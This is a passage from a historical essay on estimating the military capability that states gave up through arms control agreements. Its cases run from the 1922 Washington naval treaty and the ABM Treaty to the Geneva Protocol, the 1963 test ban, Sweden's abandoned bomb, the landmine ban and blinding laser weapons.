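The estimate starts from the last plan that officials made before they knew a pledge was likely. They may have inflated a later plan for the talks, or already removed weapons they expected to give up.

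The historian then discounts the plan by the legislature's record of funding similar ones, subtracts whatever the state bought anyway, and checks whether the money moved to a substitute that does the same job. In short:

capability forgone = planned capability × share the legislature would have funded − what the state still bought − substitutes

The share of a plan that the legislature would have funded is hard to estimate. A legislature that has paid for 60% of past plans will not necessarily pay for 60% of this one, and it may treat a ship that is three-quarters built differently from one that exists only on paper. Less money can also delay ships without reducing their number, in which case the loss depends on the year the historian measures it.

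### The American battleships of 1916

In August 1916, Congress authorized sixteen capital ships: ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which were faster and carried less armour. The program would have given the United States a battle fleet to match Britain's, but Congress appropriated only part of the money and left the rest to later votes. When the country entered the First World War in 1917, the yards turned to destroyers. Construction could begin years after authorization. Naval History and Heritage Command's *South Dakota (Battleship No. 49)* dates the laying of the ship's keel to March 1920, more than three and a half years after Congress authorized her.

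By November 1921 the US Navy had finished one of the sixteen ships. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, then opened the Washington naval conference by offering to scrap the other fifteen, which would have totaled 618,000 tons. According to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the United States had spent over $330 million on these ships, and some were 60% to more than 80% complete.

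The treaty that followed required the United States to give up less than Hughes had offered. Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship *Mutsu*, and in return the United States finished two more ships of its own. The treaty's scrapping table, reproduced by the online library ibiblio, lists thirteen unfinished American ships, two of which became aircraft carriers.

| Ships | Tons each, as designed | Complete when work stopped | Fate |
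|---|---:|---|---|
| *Colorado*, *West Virginia* | 32,600 | Work continued | Finished as battleships |
| *Washington* | 32,600 | Nearly 76% | Sunk as a target, 1924 |
| Six *South Dakota*-class battleships | 43,200 | 11% to 38% | Sold for scrap, 1923 |
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | 43,500 | About a third | Converted to aircraft carriers |
| Four other battle cruisers | 43,500 | Less than a quarter | Scrapped |

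Hughes's percentages were accurate but made the American sacrifice look larger than it was. Only the three ships of the *Colorado* type could have been more than 60% complete, and the United States kept two of them. The third, the *Washington*, was already afloat when work stopped, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS South Dakota (BB 49)* shows that even the most advanced of the six ships in the next class was well under half complete.

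The $330 million had already been spent, so it was not a cost of the renunciation, and it included money for the two ships that joined the fleet and the two that became carriers. Scrapping recovered almost none of it. TIME's *National Affairs 18th Mensiversary*, a report on the Navy's progress eighteen months after ratification, lists 24 old and unfinished ships that had cost $197,418,620 and sold for $2,257,474 as scrap, or about 1%. These figures cannot show how many battleships the country would otherwise have had.

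### Whether Congress would have paid

The size of the United States' loss depends more on what Congress would have funded than on anything in the building plan. If Congress would have paid for everything, the United States gave up eleven capital ships totalling 465,800 tons, not counting the two it finished and the two it converted. If Congress would have finished the *Washington* and the six *South Dakotas* but dropped the four least advanced battle cruisers, the loss was 291,800 tons. If it would have finished only the *Washington*, the loss was 32,600 tons.

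Thomas Buckley makes the case for a heavy discount in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994). After the war the public wanted lower taxes, and members of Congress were more interested in paying off the national debt than in expensive ships. Buckley argues that the administration of Warren Harding, who became president in March 1921, seriously doubted that Congress would finish the capital ships, let alone pay for the smaller ships that had to accompany them. Admiral William Pratt, a naval adviser at the conference, also thought it unlikely that Congress would have voted the money. But Pratt was defending a treaty he had helped to negotiate, so he had a reason to play down what the United States gave up.

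Congress's actions after the treaty support the same conclusion. It authorized no large group of new warships until December 1924, although the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers and both Britain and Japan were building them. Buckley notes that Congress would not even fund a navy of the size the treaty allowed. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it seems, because by then the treaty had removed the rival battleships that had frightened Congress.

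The votes from before the conference are better evidence, and they favored funding the program instead. Two cables to New Zealand newspapers, Papers Past's *Naval Armaments* and *Naval Policy*, report attempts in the House of Representatives to withhold money for the 1916 program until Harding called a disarmament conference. The House defeated the first in February 1921 and passed the funds, then defeated the second in April by a large majority. These votes covered only the next year's work, and a member could oppose the amendments merely because he disliked restricting the president. Still, a House determined to stop the ships could easily have used either vote to do so.

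A U.S. Navy history counts Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal for more than fifty additional first-line vessels among the policies that voters rejected in 1920. Voters could have opposed this expansion and still wanted the Navy to finish the ships already under construction.

John Maurer, in the same collection as Buckley, rejects Bruce Berkowitz's view that the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have stopped the ships anyway. Maurer cites evidence of what Harding meant to do if the talks failed. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, wrote in his diary in October 1921 that Harding felt strongly about building the six battle cruisers. Lodge did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept the American offer. Harding told a journalist that if the other powers refused, the United States would join the race, and he expected a refusal to win Congress over.

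If Harding was right, Congress's reluctance to pay for battleships in 1921 is weak evidence of what it would have done without a treaty. A deal still seemed possible then, and members might have been much less reluctant if Japan had publicly refused one.

Maurer estimates that another year's work would have advanced the ships by 20 or 25 percentage points. At that pace the Navy would have finished the leading *South Dakotas* around the end of 1924 and the rest by about 1926. Congress had been slow to provide money since the war, so a delay of a few years is plausible, but it is less plausible that Congress would have refused completely to finish ships that were a third built while Japan was building its own. The United States probably gave up several battleships it would otherwise have had by the late 1920s, though not the whole fleet that Hughes offered to scrap.

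Little of the money went to substitutes. Naval appropriations fell from $540 million in fiscal year 1922 to about $340 million in 1924, partly because the Navy was still shrinking after the war. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* turned out to be valuable carriers, but few people in 1922 would have accepted two experimental ships in place of eleven capital ships.

The restraint was costly but could still have been a good bargain. Buckley gives an estimate of about 10 to 11 to 9 for the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital ship tonnage in 1928 if all three powers had completed their programs. The treaty set the ratio at 10 to 10 to 6.

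### Britain and Japan

Britain had much less under construction. It had stopped work on three large battle cruisers at the end of the war, and Hughes asked it to give up four new ones, totalling 172,000 tons, that it had not yet laid down. The British government disliked the expense of a naval race, but by Maurer's account it had reluctantly decided by early 1921 to keep up with the Americans, and it expected to build at least eight new capital ships. It built two under the treaty. Britain had therefore intended to build the ships it gave up, but Parliament still had to pay for most of them, and Lloyd George's government was looking hard for ways to spend less.

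The number of ships scrapped would be a misleading measure of what Britain gave up. In 1926 the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that Britain had scrapped twenty capital ships under the treaty (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 November 1926 vol 200 cc16-7*). Most were old and expensive to run, and Hughes acknowledged in his proposal that Britain had already scrapped some of the ships on his list.

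Japan planned a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers. Hughes's list included eight Japanese ships that existed only as plans, and seven that Japan had launched, was building or had gathered material for. Japan kept one of the seven, the *Mutsu*. Two others, the *Tosa* and the *Kaga*, were due for completion in 1922, so Japan gave up some ships it was very close to having.

Japan was less committed to the rest of its program. Before the conference, naval leaders in Tokyo considered several smaller programs and even a freeze at the existing size. Maurer reports that they were willing to abandon most of the plan if Japan could have 70% of American capital ship strength. The treaty gave them 60%, along with a ban on new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific. A budget would show the ships Japan gave up, but not that its naval leaders had wanted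 them mainly to maintain a ratio.

### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

The Washington case depends on money that Congress had not yet voted. In the second case, Congress had already cut the plan before the treaty, so estimating the discount takes less guesswork.

President Nixon announced the Safeguard missile defense system in March 1969. The plan called for twelve sites at an estimated cost of $6 billion to $7 billion. The first were to protect American missile silos against a Soviet attack. In August 1969 an amendment to stop the program failed in the Senate on a 50 to 50 vote. Over the next two years Congress confined Safeguard to four missile fields, in North Dakota, Montana, Missouri and Wyoming, and refused to pay for preparing the sites that would have defended the rest of the country. The army began building only in North Dakota and Montana.

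The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, one around the capital and one at a missile field, with 100 interceptors per site. The US Army stopped work on its Montana site almost at once. The administration asked for money to defend Washington, but Congress refused. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site, which was all the United States was building by then.

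The 1972 treaty forbade ten of the sites in Nixon's plan. It forbade three of the four sites that Congress had accepted and stopped one of the two under construction. Downs and colleagues called the treaty shallow in its early years. Congress's record mostly supports that view on the ten sites, but the view is less convincing on the Montana site, which the army was already building with money from Congress.

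Congress wanted Safeguard less than even its appropriations suggest. Nixon's officials had argued that negotiators needed the system as a bargaining chip, and some senators voted for it for that reason. An appropriation normally shows that the legislature wanted a weapon, but these senators were partly funding something to give up in negotiations, so the historian has to read the debate as well as the vote.

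The North Dakota site reached full operation on 1 October 1975. The next day the House voted to close it, and the army shut it down in February 1976. Safeguard had cost about $6 billion, roughly what Nixon had estimated for all twelve sites. The two totals do not cover exactly the same things, however, and prices had risen a good deal since his estimate.

The treaty was part of the reason the remaining site was not worth running. The Soviet Union could overwhelm 100 interceptors with the multiple warheads it was putting on its missiles, and the treaty barred the United States from adding more. The closure is good evidence that one small site was useless. It is much weaker evidence that the United States lost nothing by forgoing four sites with no limit on interceptors, though Congress's behaviour before 1972 suggests that it would not have been eager to pay for those either.

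The army also kept researching a successor called Site Defense, so some of the money stayed in missile defence. The treaty left the United States some ability to reverse its decision.

### How budgets mislead

Governments hide some of what they buy. The United States paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, partly out of an army account called Expediting Production, and most members of Congress did not know. Modern budgets contain classified lines with code names and no useful description. Secrecy hides planned spending and also makes it hard to discount that spending for the chance that a program would have been canceled. Most legislators cannot refuse to fund a weapon they do not know about, so their voting record is no guide to whether it would have gone ahead.

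A public budget can also include a weapons program's funds without identifying them. In April 1969, seven weeks before Kissinger ordered the review of chemical and biological weapons, a New York Times editorial complained that nobody had been able to work out since 1964 how much the government was spending on them. *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007) reports that the editorial objected to the Pentagon scattering the research funds through its budget under uninformative descriptions. An outsider who found no biological weapons program in that budget would have been wrong to conclude that there was none.

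A department can disguise a project in its budget, but other records sometimes reveal it, such as the notices that tell possible contractors what the department wants made. Representative Richard McCarthy, who had been pressing the Pentagon about chemical weapons, pointed out that in February 1969 it had advertised for development of a new chemical cluster weapon.

Dual-use projects cause a different problem, because one budget line pays for both a renounced activity and a permitted one. After 1969 American laboratories could study dangerous germs for defence but not to make weapons, and many of the salaries, buildings and experiments would be the same for either purpose. When the army closed the Safeguard site, its long-range radar stayed in use to warn of missile attack. Counting the radar's whole cost as money wasted on missile defence would overstate the loss.

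Giving up a weapons program with a small budget can still be a large loss. The wheat rust that the United States stopped replacing in 1969 cost so little that a historian who looked only at the largest programs would have missed it. The laser weapons that the US Army was developing in the early 1990s were also a minor expense by Pentagon standards. Spending is a fair guide to how many battleships a country gave up, because battleships are expensive and most of the money goes into building them, but it is a poor guide for weapons that a few dozen specialists can develop in a laboratory.

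Destroying weapons can cost far more than keeping them. The United States spent roughly $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons and finished in 2023. This was a real expense, but it does not measure lost military capability, since much of the stockpile was old and some of it was leaking. The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons also does not account for the whole bill, because Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of the stockpile.

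## Lobbying by the armed services and weapons laboratories

Lobbying is better evidence of how much the people who would have used a weapon minded losing it than a budget, which shows only what the government spent. Officers and laboratory directors usually know a weapon better than anyone else in government, and fighting for it means giving up something, such as favours in the legislature or the goodwill of a president who wants the agreement. They would hardly do this for a weapon that didn't matter to them, so their opposition suggests that renouncing it would be a loss, though possibly to a single branch rather than to the state.

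Historians find this opposition in testimony, letters from commanders, internal memoranda and the conditions a service sets for supporting ratification. Testimony is useful because a hostile senator can press an officer on the weak points in his argument, though the officer has usually rehearsed. Letters show which commanders were willing to sign. Memoranda tend to be franker. The conditions are often the most useful, since they show what the service would accept in place of the weapon.

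### Reading a side payment

A service that drops its objections in return for money has put a rough price on its loss. Suppose a treaty would stop work that a laboratory values at $50 million a year, and the government would pay up to $200 million a year for the laboratory's support. They could settle on any figure in between. If the laboratory is free to refuse, then

loss to the laboratory ≤ payment it accepts ≤ value of its support to the government

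The payment a laboratory accepts is an upper limit on its loss. A laboratory that settled for $60 million was not losing much, but one that got $190 million may only have bargained well with a desperate government. A laboratory that turned down $40 million was probably losing more than that, unless it was holding out for a better offer.

The payment does not set a ceiling on a service's loss if the service expects the president to overrule it, because it will then accept whatever it can get. The ceiling is also too high if the payment includes money the service would have received anyway. It applies only to the service's loss, which can be much larger or smaller than the state's.

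### The Chemical Warfare Service and the Geneva Protocol

The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service began as a wartime organization, and Brigadier General Amos Fries had to lobby to preserve it after the First World War. According to *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, he gave speeches and wrote articles that sensationalized the danger of disbanding it, and he recruited the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society to help. Congress made the service a permanent branch of the army in 1920, and Fries became its chief.

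The United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925, and the same allies tried to stop the Senate from approving it. More than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society, meeting in Los Angeles that August, called the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety. *U.S. Ratification Failure* also describes opposition from veterans' groups, which is surprising because some of their members had been gassed. The largest of these groups, the American Legion, officially opposed ratification. According to *Poison Gas*, a newspaper report from San Francisco, Legion members asked President Coolidge in November 1926 to withdraw his support. A member who favoured the treaty insisted, with no way of knowing, that nine-tenths of any Legion post would vote for it.

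According to the Harvard Crimson's *Geneva Protocol on CBW*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee received the Protocol in January 1926 and reported it favourably six months later, and the full Senate debated it for one day in December. The reference publisher EBSCO says the Protocol's supporters then withdrew it without a vote because they were sure they would lose. The Senate returned it to the president in 1947, and the United States ratified it in 1975.

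The Washington naval conference had produced an earlier convention against chemical warfare, which never entered into force, as *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) notes. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, reports that the Senate received this convention favourably, perhaps because the delegation that negotiated it included a senator. Because nothing obvious had happened by 1926 to make gas more useful in war, the change in the Senate more likely reflects the lobbying, and the absence of a senator to answer it, than a new military judgement.

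Most of the loss from renouncing gas would have fallen on the Chemical Warfare Service. *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* describes the military as sceptical of the value of gas, with the Service among those who defended it as a deterrent. The Protocol banned the use of gas but not its possession, so the army could have kept stocks to retaliate with, as several countries that ratified it did. But the Service would have found it harder to ask Congress for money for a weapon the United States had promised not to use first.

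Because the lobby prevented ratification, historians also have unusually direct evidence of how the United States behaved without the obligation. Presidents abided by the Protocol anyway, which suggests that the country would have given up very little by ratifying it. The evidence is imperfect because most of the other great powers had ratified, and an American president who expected them to keep their word had less reason to want gas.

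Before the Senate gave up on the Protocol, nobody seems to have independently tested the claim that gas was needed. Opponents of the Protocol often pointed out that 25% of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with 3% of gas casualties. These figures may be evidence that gas was less cruel than its reputation, but they are not evidence that an army would fight worse without it.

### The price of the 1963 test ban

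The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The negotiators in Moscow had first discussed a comprehensive ban, but gave it up because they could not agree on how to monitor underground tests. A comprehensive ban would have met much stiffer resistance in Washington. According to an *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded on 22 June that such a ban was incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for adequate on-site inspection.

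The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August, lists several disadvantages of the actual treaty. Under it, the United States could not overtake the probable Soviet lead in very powerful weapons, while the Soviet Union could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. Both countries would miss knowledge about the effects of nuclear explosions that only tests in the open could supply, and any missile defence they built would be somewhat worse.

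Yet the Chiefs wrote that they had never regarded the very powerful weapons as important. Their most serious reservation was a fear that "euphoria" in the West would make the public less willing to pay for defence. They thought the treaty's political gains, such as a deeper split between the Soviet Union and China, could outweigh the technical losses, and they agreed to support it "if adequate safeguards are established".

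They wanted an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric promised all this to the Senate on 23 August. He also promised that the underground program would cover as many of the aims of the tests the United States would have held without a treaty as was feasible. Historians seldom get such a direct statement about what a state would have done without a treaty, and the government was promising to stay as close to that as the treaty allowed.

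President Kennedy repeated the promises in a letter of 10 September. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* credits this letter with winning over Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. It would have failed if fifteen supporters had voted against it, so the Chiefs' support mattered a good deal to Kennedy.

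The first costs appear in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a closed hearing on 31 October. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which funded the laboratories, raised its operating budget for weapons that year by about 14%, from $688.3 million to $783.0 million. It needed no new appropriation because it had money left over from the year before. It also asked for $17.9 million for twelve building projects.

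| Safeguard | First steps | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | More tests, and new buildings at the Nevada site | The United States tested underground until September 1992 |
| Laboratories | New buildings at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | Congress set up a program in 1993 to preserve weapons skills without tests |
| Readiness to test in the atmosphere | Aircraft, and a base on Johnston Island in the Pacific | President Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred spending on it in 1993 |
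| Detection | Plans for more monitoring and research | Later safeguards kept it and listed intelligence separately |

One of the twelve projects was a $255,000 cafeteria extension at Livermore, which had no obvious role in offsetting a Soviet advantage. The AEC itself called the projects a continuation of existing programs, and in describing them it complained about trailers, crowding and wartime huts. The laboratories had evidently wanted much of this already, so counting all of it as compensation overstates what they were given for their support.

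Craig Hosmer, a congressman from California, told the hearing that full safeguards would need about $1 billion in capital and another $250 million a year. His estimate included the Defense Department's share, which the AEC's figures leave out. Neither the Chiefs nor the laboratories had refused a smaller sum, so his estimate does not establish the minimum they lost.

The laboratories probably gained more than they lost, since they kept their tests and received money and buildings. The state gave up some knowledge of weapons effects and a class of weapon that the Chiefs had not thought important. The Chiefs reached that view of the weapon after consulting the laboratories, the CIA, the State Department and others. That is a broader check than most military claims receive, but nearly everyone they consulted worked for a president who wanted the treaty.

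Carl Walske, the Pentagon's nuclear assistant, said in 1971 that without the underground tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. His job gave him a reason to praise underground testing, but the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, makes a similar point with regret, saying that the 1963 test ban treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The superpowers gave up little under the treaty because underground tests could serve most of the same purposes as the tests it banned.

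### Sweden's bomb and Sweden's aircraft

Sweden's armed forces wanted nuclear weapons before its politicians had decided whether to acquire them. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes how, within weeks of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the military asked the national defence research agency to look into nuclear weapons. The commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for them in 1954. The following year the agency concluded that Sweden could build them if it had plutonium, and its scientists designed a program for 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invasion.

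The governing Social Democrats were divided, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept postponing the decision. In 1958 parliament funded research on protection against nuclear weapons, but not a program to build them. The agency continued to study weapons design under the label of protection research.

By then the services were considering what nuclear weapons would cost them. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and feared that they would lose out in later budgets. The air force had a new fighter aircraft to pay for, and in the spring of 1961 its representative on a secret planning group asked the staff to "make clear which conventional arms could be acquired for the nuclear weapons money". Gerner reports this in *The Swedish Defense Doctrine in the Postwar Era*, citing the historian Wilhelm Agrell, who had worked through the group's files. The air force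 had supported nuclear weapons in the early 1950s, but its representative now told the group that the air force chief, General Torsten Rapp, was sceptical too.

The 1962 plan was incoherent. It still described nuclear weapons as the only effective defence, but it recommended conventional forces and left no room in the budget for nuclear ones. In Agrell's view, the air force had stopped seeking nuclear weapons to protect its existing organization, and the military changed its strategic arguments only afterwards.

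Gerner gives politics more weight. Parliament had repeatedly put off a decision, and in 1959 refused money for research on building a weapon. He thinks the military must have known by the end of the 1950s that it would not get the bomb, and that the 1962 plan was therefore an orderly retreat. If he is right, the air force gave up nothing by changing sides, so its change of mind is weaker evidence that the bomb was a bad bargain. I find Agrell's account more persuasive because the air force secretly asked a specific question about money. But they could both be right, since the air force had little reason to risk an aircraft for a weapon that parliament might never approve.

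A group working for the commander-in-chief disagreed with the air force about the cost. In another secret military study, in February 1962, it estimated that 100 weapons and the means to deliver them would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor. Building them between 1965 and 1975 would take about 5% of the defence budget, and the group thought this would not significantly harm other weapons programmes. However, the group favoured nuclear weapons, so it had a reason to make them look affordable. The air force's worry was also reasonable. Even though Sweden had no bomb to pay for, the air force's new aircraft, the Viggen, took so much money that the commander-in-chief later warned that the number of squadrons might have to fall by half.

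Rapp succeeded Swedlund as commander-in-chief in October 1961, and his views seem to have changed with his job. The National Security Archive's *Will China Help Pakistan Get the Bomb* (2016), which draws on American intelligence reports, describes how he persistently sought money for nuclear weapons research in the mid-1960s. A commander-in-chief could more easily want to keep every option open than an air force chief, who had to worry about aircraft. Research was also far cheaper than an arsenal, so Rapp may have believed all along that Sweden should know how to build a bomb without acquiring one.

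When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, it gave up an option rather than a weapon it planned to have, because the government had refused two years earlier to fund the preparations the military wanted. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, argues that Sweden could not have afforded a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear force together. A Swedish bomb would therefore have meant cutting welfare or conventional forces, so Sweden lost less by going without it than the military's plans of the 1950s suggest.

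No outside body tested the claim that Sweden needed nuclear weapons to stop an invasion. The air force was not neutral, but it had the expertise to judge the claim and a reason to doubt it, so it was a better critic than most outsiders would have been.

### American commanders and the mine ban

In March 1996 General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered a review of whether the United States needed antipersonnel landmines. Two months later President Clinton announced that he would seek a worldwide ban but keep the mines to defend South Korea. Canada then began faster negotiations, which led to the Mine Ban Convention of 1997.

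American commanders publicly opposed a Senate bill to outlaw anti-personnel mines. On 10 July 1997, the chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, all the service chiefs and nine regional and functional commanders signed a letter against it. DVIDS's *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land*, a Pentagon news report, adds that retired officers sent their own letter on 21 July, and that opponents of the bill warned of up to 35% more casualties without self-destructing mines.

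The United States joined the final talks on the landmine ban in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for changes. According to Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, it failed to get a transition period to phase out the mines, including those in Korea, or permission to keep its antitank systems, which had antipersonnel mines mixed in. Clinton refused to sign, and Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* reports that he had wanted to but would not defy the united Joint Chiefs.

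Clinton also thanked the Chiefs for changing their position three times to bring the country closer to the treaty. This suggests that they could do without some of what they had first called necessary. Their last position is therefore better evidence than their first of what they expected to lose. By September they seem to have been ready to give up the mines in Korea by 2006, if they could keep the antitank systems.

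After refusing to sign the landmine ban, Clinton told the Pentagon to develop alternatives by 2003, and by 2006 for Korea, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*. *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First* (Leklem, 1998) reports that the following May his administration pledged to sign by 2006 if it found "suitable alternatives". If the alternatives had worked, the country would have lost almost no capability by signing. But the pledge gave the Pentagon little reason to hurry, because it could keep the mines as long as it found nothing suitable.

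Landmines did not have a branch of their own, as gas did in 1926. No general's career depended on them, and the commanders who signed the letter came from every service. This makes it more likely that they were worried about a loss to the state, or at least to its forces in Korea. But the commanders had to give up almost nothing to keep the mines, not even an aircraft, so their letter shows that they preferred having the mines but not how much they valued them.

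The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had ordered the review that supported the Korean exception, so it was not independent. The closest thing to an outside test was a study by Human Rights Watch and a Vietnam veterans' foundation, both of which were campaigning for the treaty. *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997), published by Human Rights Watch, announced the study, which examined fifteen volumes of the army's own documents on mine warfare in Korea and Vietnam and concluded that they seriously undermined the case for exceptions. Human Rights Watch also found support for a ban within the military. The army had collected this documentary evidence for its own purposes, which makes it harder to dismiss than the campaigners' opinions.

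The argument continued after the refusal. The Wilson Quarterly's *Defending Land Mines* summarizes a 2000 article in which John Troxell of the US Army War College feared that the country would give up a valuable weapon. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank that favoured the ban, replied in effect that American forces had not used their mixed mines in Kosovo, even though stopping tanks mattered there. That is fair evidence against a general need for the mines, but weaker evidence about Korea, where a large army might have invaded at short notice and no war came to test the claim.

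### Exaggeration and silence

The armed services have good reasons to exaggerate. Gerner describes Wiberg's law, a half-joking rule that Swedish researchers named after Håkan Wiberg. According to the rule, the military will claim that 3% more money would make it far stronger, while a 1% cut might leave it unable to act at all. A historian who took such claims literally would conclude that every renunciation severely damaged the state's defence.

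A service can also demand compensation for something it does not expect to lose. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service noted that some senators considering the later ban on all nuclear tests might think the United States would never test again anyway, but still use the treaty to extract promises of money for the nuclear laboratories. The promised money would then reflect the value of their votes, and giving up tests could itself cost the country nothing.

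Silence from the armed services is even harder to interpret. Serving officers have to obey once the president has decided, and many will stop objecting in public long before they change their minds. The Joint Chiefs argued for biological weapons in a closed meeting in 1969, yet Melvin Laird, then defense secretary, later remembered no objection. Retired officers are freer to speak, but they disagree with one another. On the day retired commanders wrote to defend landmines, Human Rights Watch published an appeal from retired generals to ban them.

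A service may also keep quiet because open support would hurt its case. By 1965 the Swedish commander-in-chief no longer asked for nuclear weapons and called the decision a political matter. But in the same report he asked for money to continue the research, which suggests that the military had not lost interest.

A new weapon that no unit operates yet may have only a few engineers to lobby for it, because the officers who would eventually depend on it are still training on something else. Renouncing it at that stage will provoke little protest, even if it would later have become important.

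## Programs cancelled before and after an agreement

The order of events can be evidence of sacrifice even when a weapon is too new to have many defenders. If a government ends a program for its own reasons before talks begin, it sacrifices nothing by signing the agreement. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it had none to give up under the 1972 convention. If a government ends the program during the talks, the talks may have been the reason. If it signs first and then gives up a weapon that was funded and working, the agreement probably required a sacrifice.

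Governments can anticipate talks. One that expects a ban may cancel a program early and take credit for leading the way, so the cancellation seems unrelated to the talks that caused it. Another may keep a hopeless program going so that it can trade it away, which makes ending it look like a concession. A weapon that a state destroys after signing may have been due for retirement anyway.

It can be hard to decide when talks began. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), but governments did not negotiate over one until January 1995. In between, in December 1983, the US Army cancelled a laser for tanks and helicopters that could blind soldiers as well as their periscopes. The reported reasons for the cancellation are more helpful here than its date, because neither had anything to do with Sweden's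 proposal. NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled* reports that the project did not survive a ranking of the Army's research priorities, and Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) attributes its end to excessive weight.

### Ten laser programs

In that report, published in May 1995, Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser weapons, most of them previously unknown to the public. The military described them as devices for disrupting enemy optics, from binoculars to infrared sensors. Human Rights Watch thought all ten could also blind people.

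It counted five of the ten programs as active and five as dormant. Some had ended, at least officially, for reasons unrelated to any treaty. The Army cancelled Perseus, a rifle grenade that gave off a blinding flash, in 1992. Coronet Prince, an Air Force pod for attacking the optics of air defences, completed its flight tests in 1989 and then lost its funding to budget cuts. *Optical warfare* (Haystead, 1997) reports its manager as saying that eye-safety rules had never affected the program. Cobra, a laser rifle, had lost a competition for an Army contract. Counting all ten programs as losses from the blinding laser ban would therefore exaggerate what the state gave up.

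The winner of that competition, the Laser Countermeasure System, was the closest to production, and the Army wanted about 2,500 of them. It weighed 42 pounds and consisted of a backpack of equipment and a laser mounted on an M-16 rifle. The soldier swept the landscape with a weak beam, which enemy lenses reflected, and then fired a stronger beam at the source of the reflection. The stronger beam overloaded electronic sensors. If the target was a pair of binoculars, the lenses concentrated the beam on the user's eye. Army lawyers wrote in 1994 that the weapon might permanently blind people at up to 1,000 metres.

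### From January to October 1995

In January 1995 governments were preparing to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that 25 countries supported adding a protocol on blinding lasers and only the United States opposed it. Michael Matheson, the American delegate, said the trouble a protocol would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. In February President Clinton wrote to two members of Congress that lasers would divert attention from landmines.

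That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" for sale at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised the device's ability to injure eyes. In June, a month after the Human Rights Watch report, the US Army decided to buy its first fifty Laser Countermeasure Systems. The Pentagon was reviewing its policy on such weapons at about the same time. The Army acknowledged in July that its requirements documents were incomplete and that it had no specific tactics for using lasers. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding.

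| Date in 1995 | The weapon | Policy and negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | The Army awards a production contract | |
| 1 September | | Perry bans lasers designed to blind the naked eye permanently and supports a treaty |
| 20 September | The Army says Perry's ban does not affect its plans | |
| 25 September | | The review conference opens in Vienna |
| 5 October | Deputy Defense Secretary John White orders the Army to stop | Negotiators finish the text of the protocol |
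| 6 October | | The committee adopts the text |
| 12 October | The Pentagon announces the cancellation | |
| 13 October | | The conference adopts the protocol |

Accounts of the August contract differ. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) puts it at $16.8 million for fifty prototypes and 25 low-power training units, while the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995) gives $12 million for twenty weapons. McCall's *Blinded by the Light* (1997) explains most of the difference: the Army ordered twenty first, with thirty more and the training units to follow. By the time of the cancellation, the Army had spent $23 million on the project and planned to spend another $17 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, so cancelling could save only the $17 million.

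White ordered the cancellation during the conference, eight days before it adopted the protocol, so the date alone does not establish whether the treaty caused his decision. Two sources could mislead a historian about the timing. A caption in Arkin's article puts the cancellation in the wake of the ban, which would make it look as if the treaty had ended the program. The State Department's covering letter in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997) dates the protocol to May 1996, which would make the cancellation seem to have come seven months earlier and perhaps independently.

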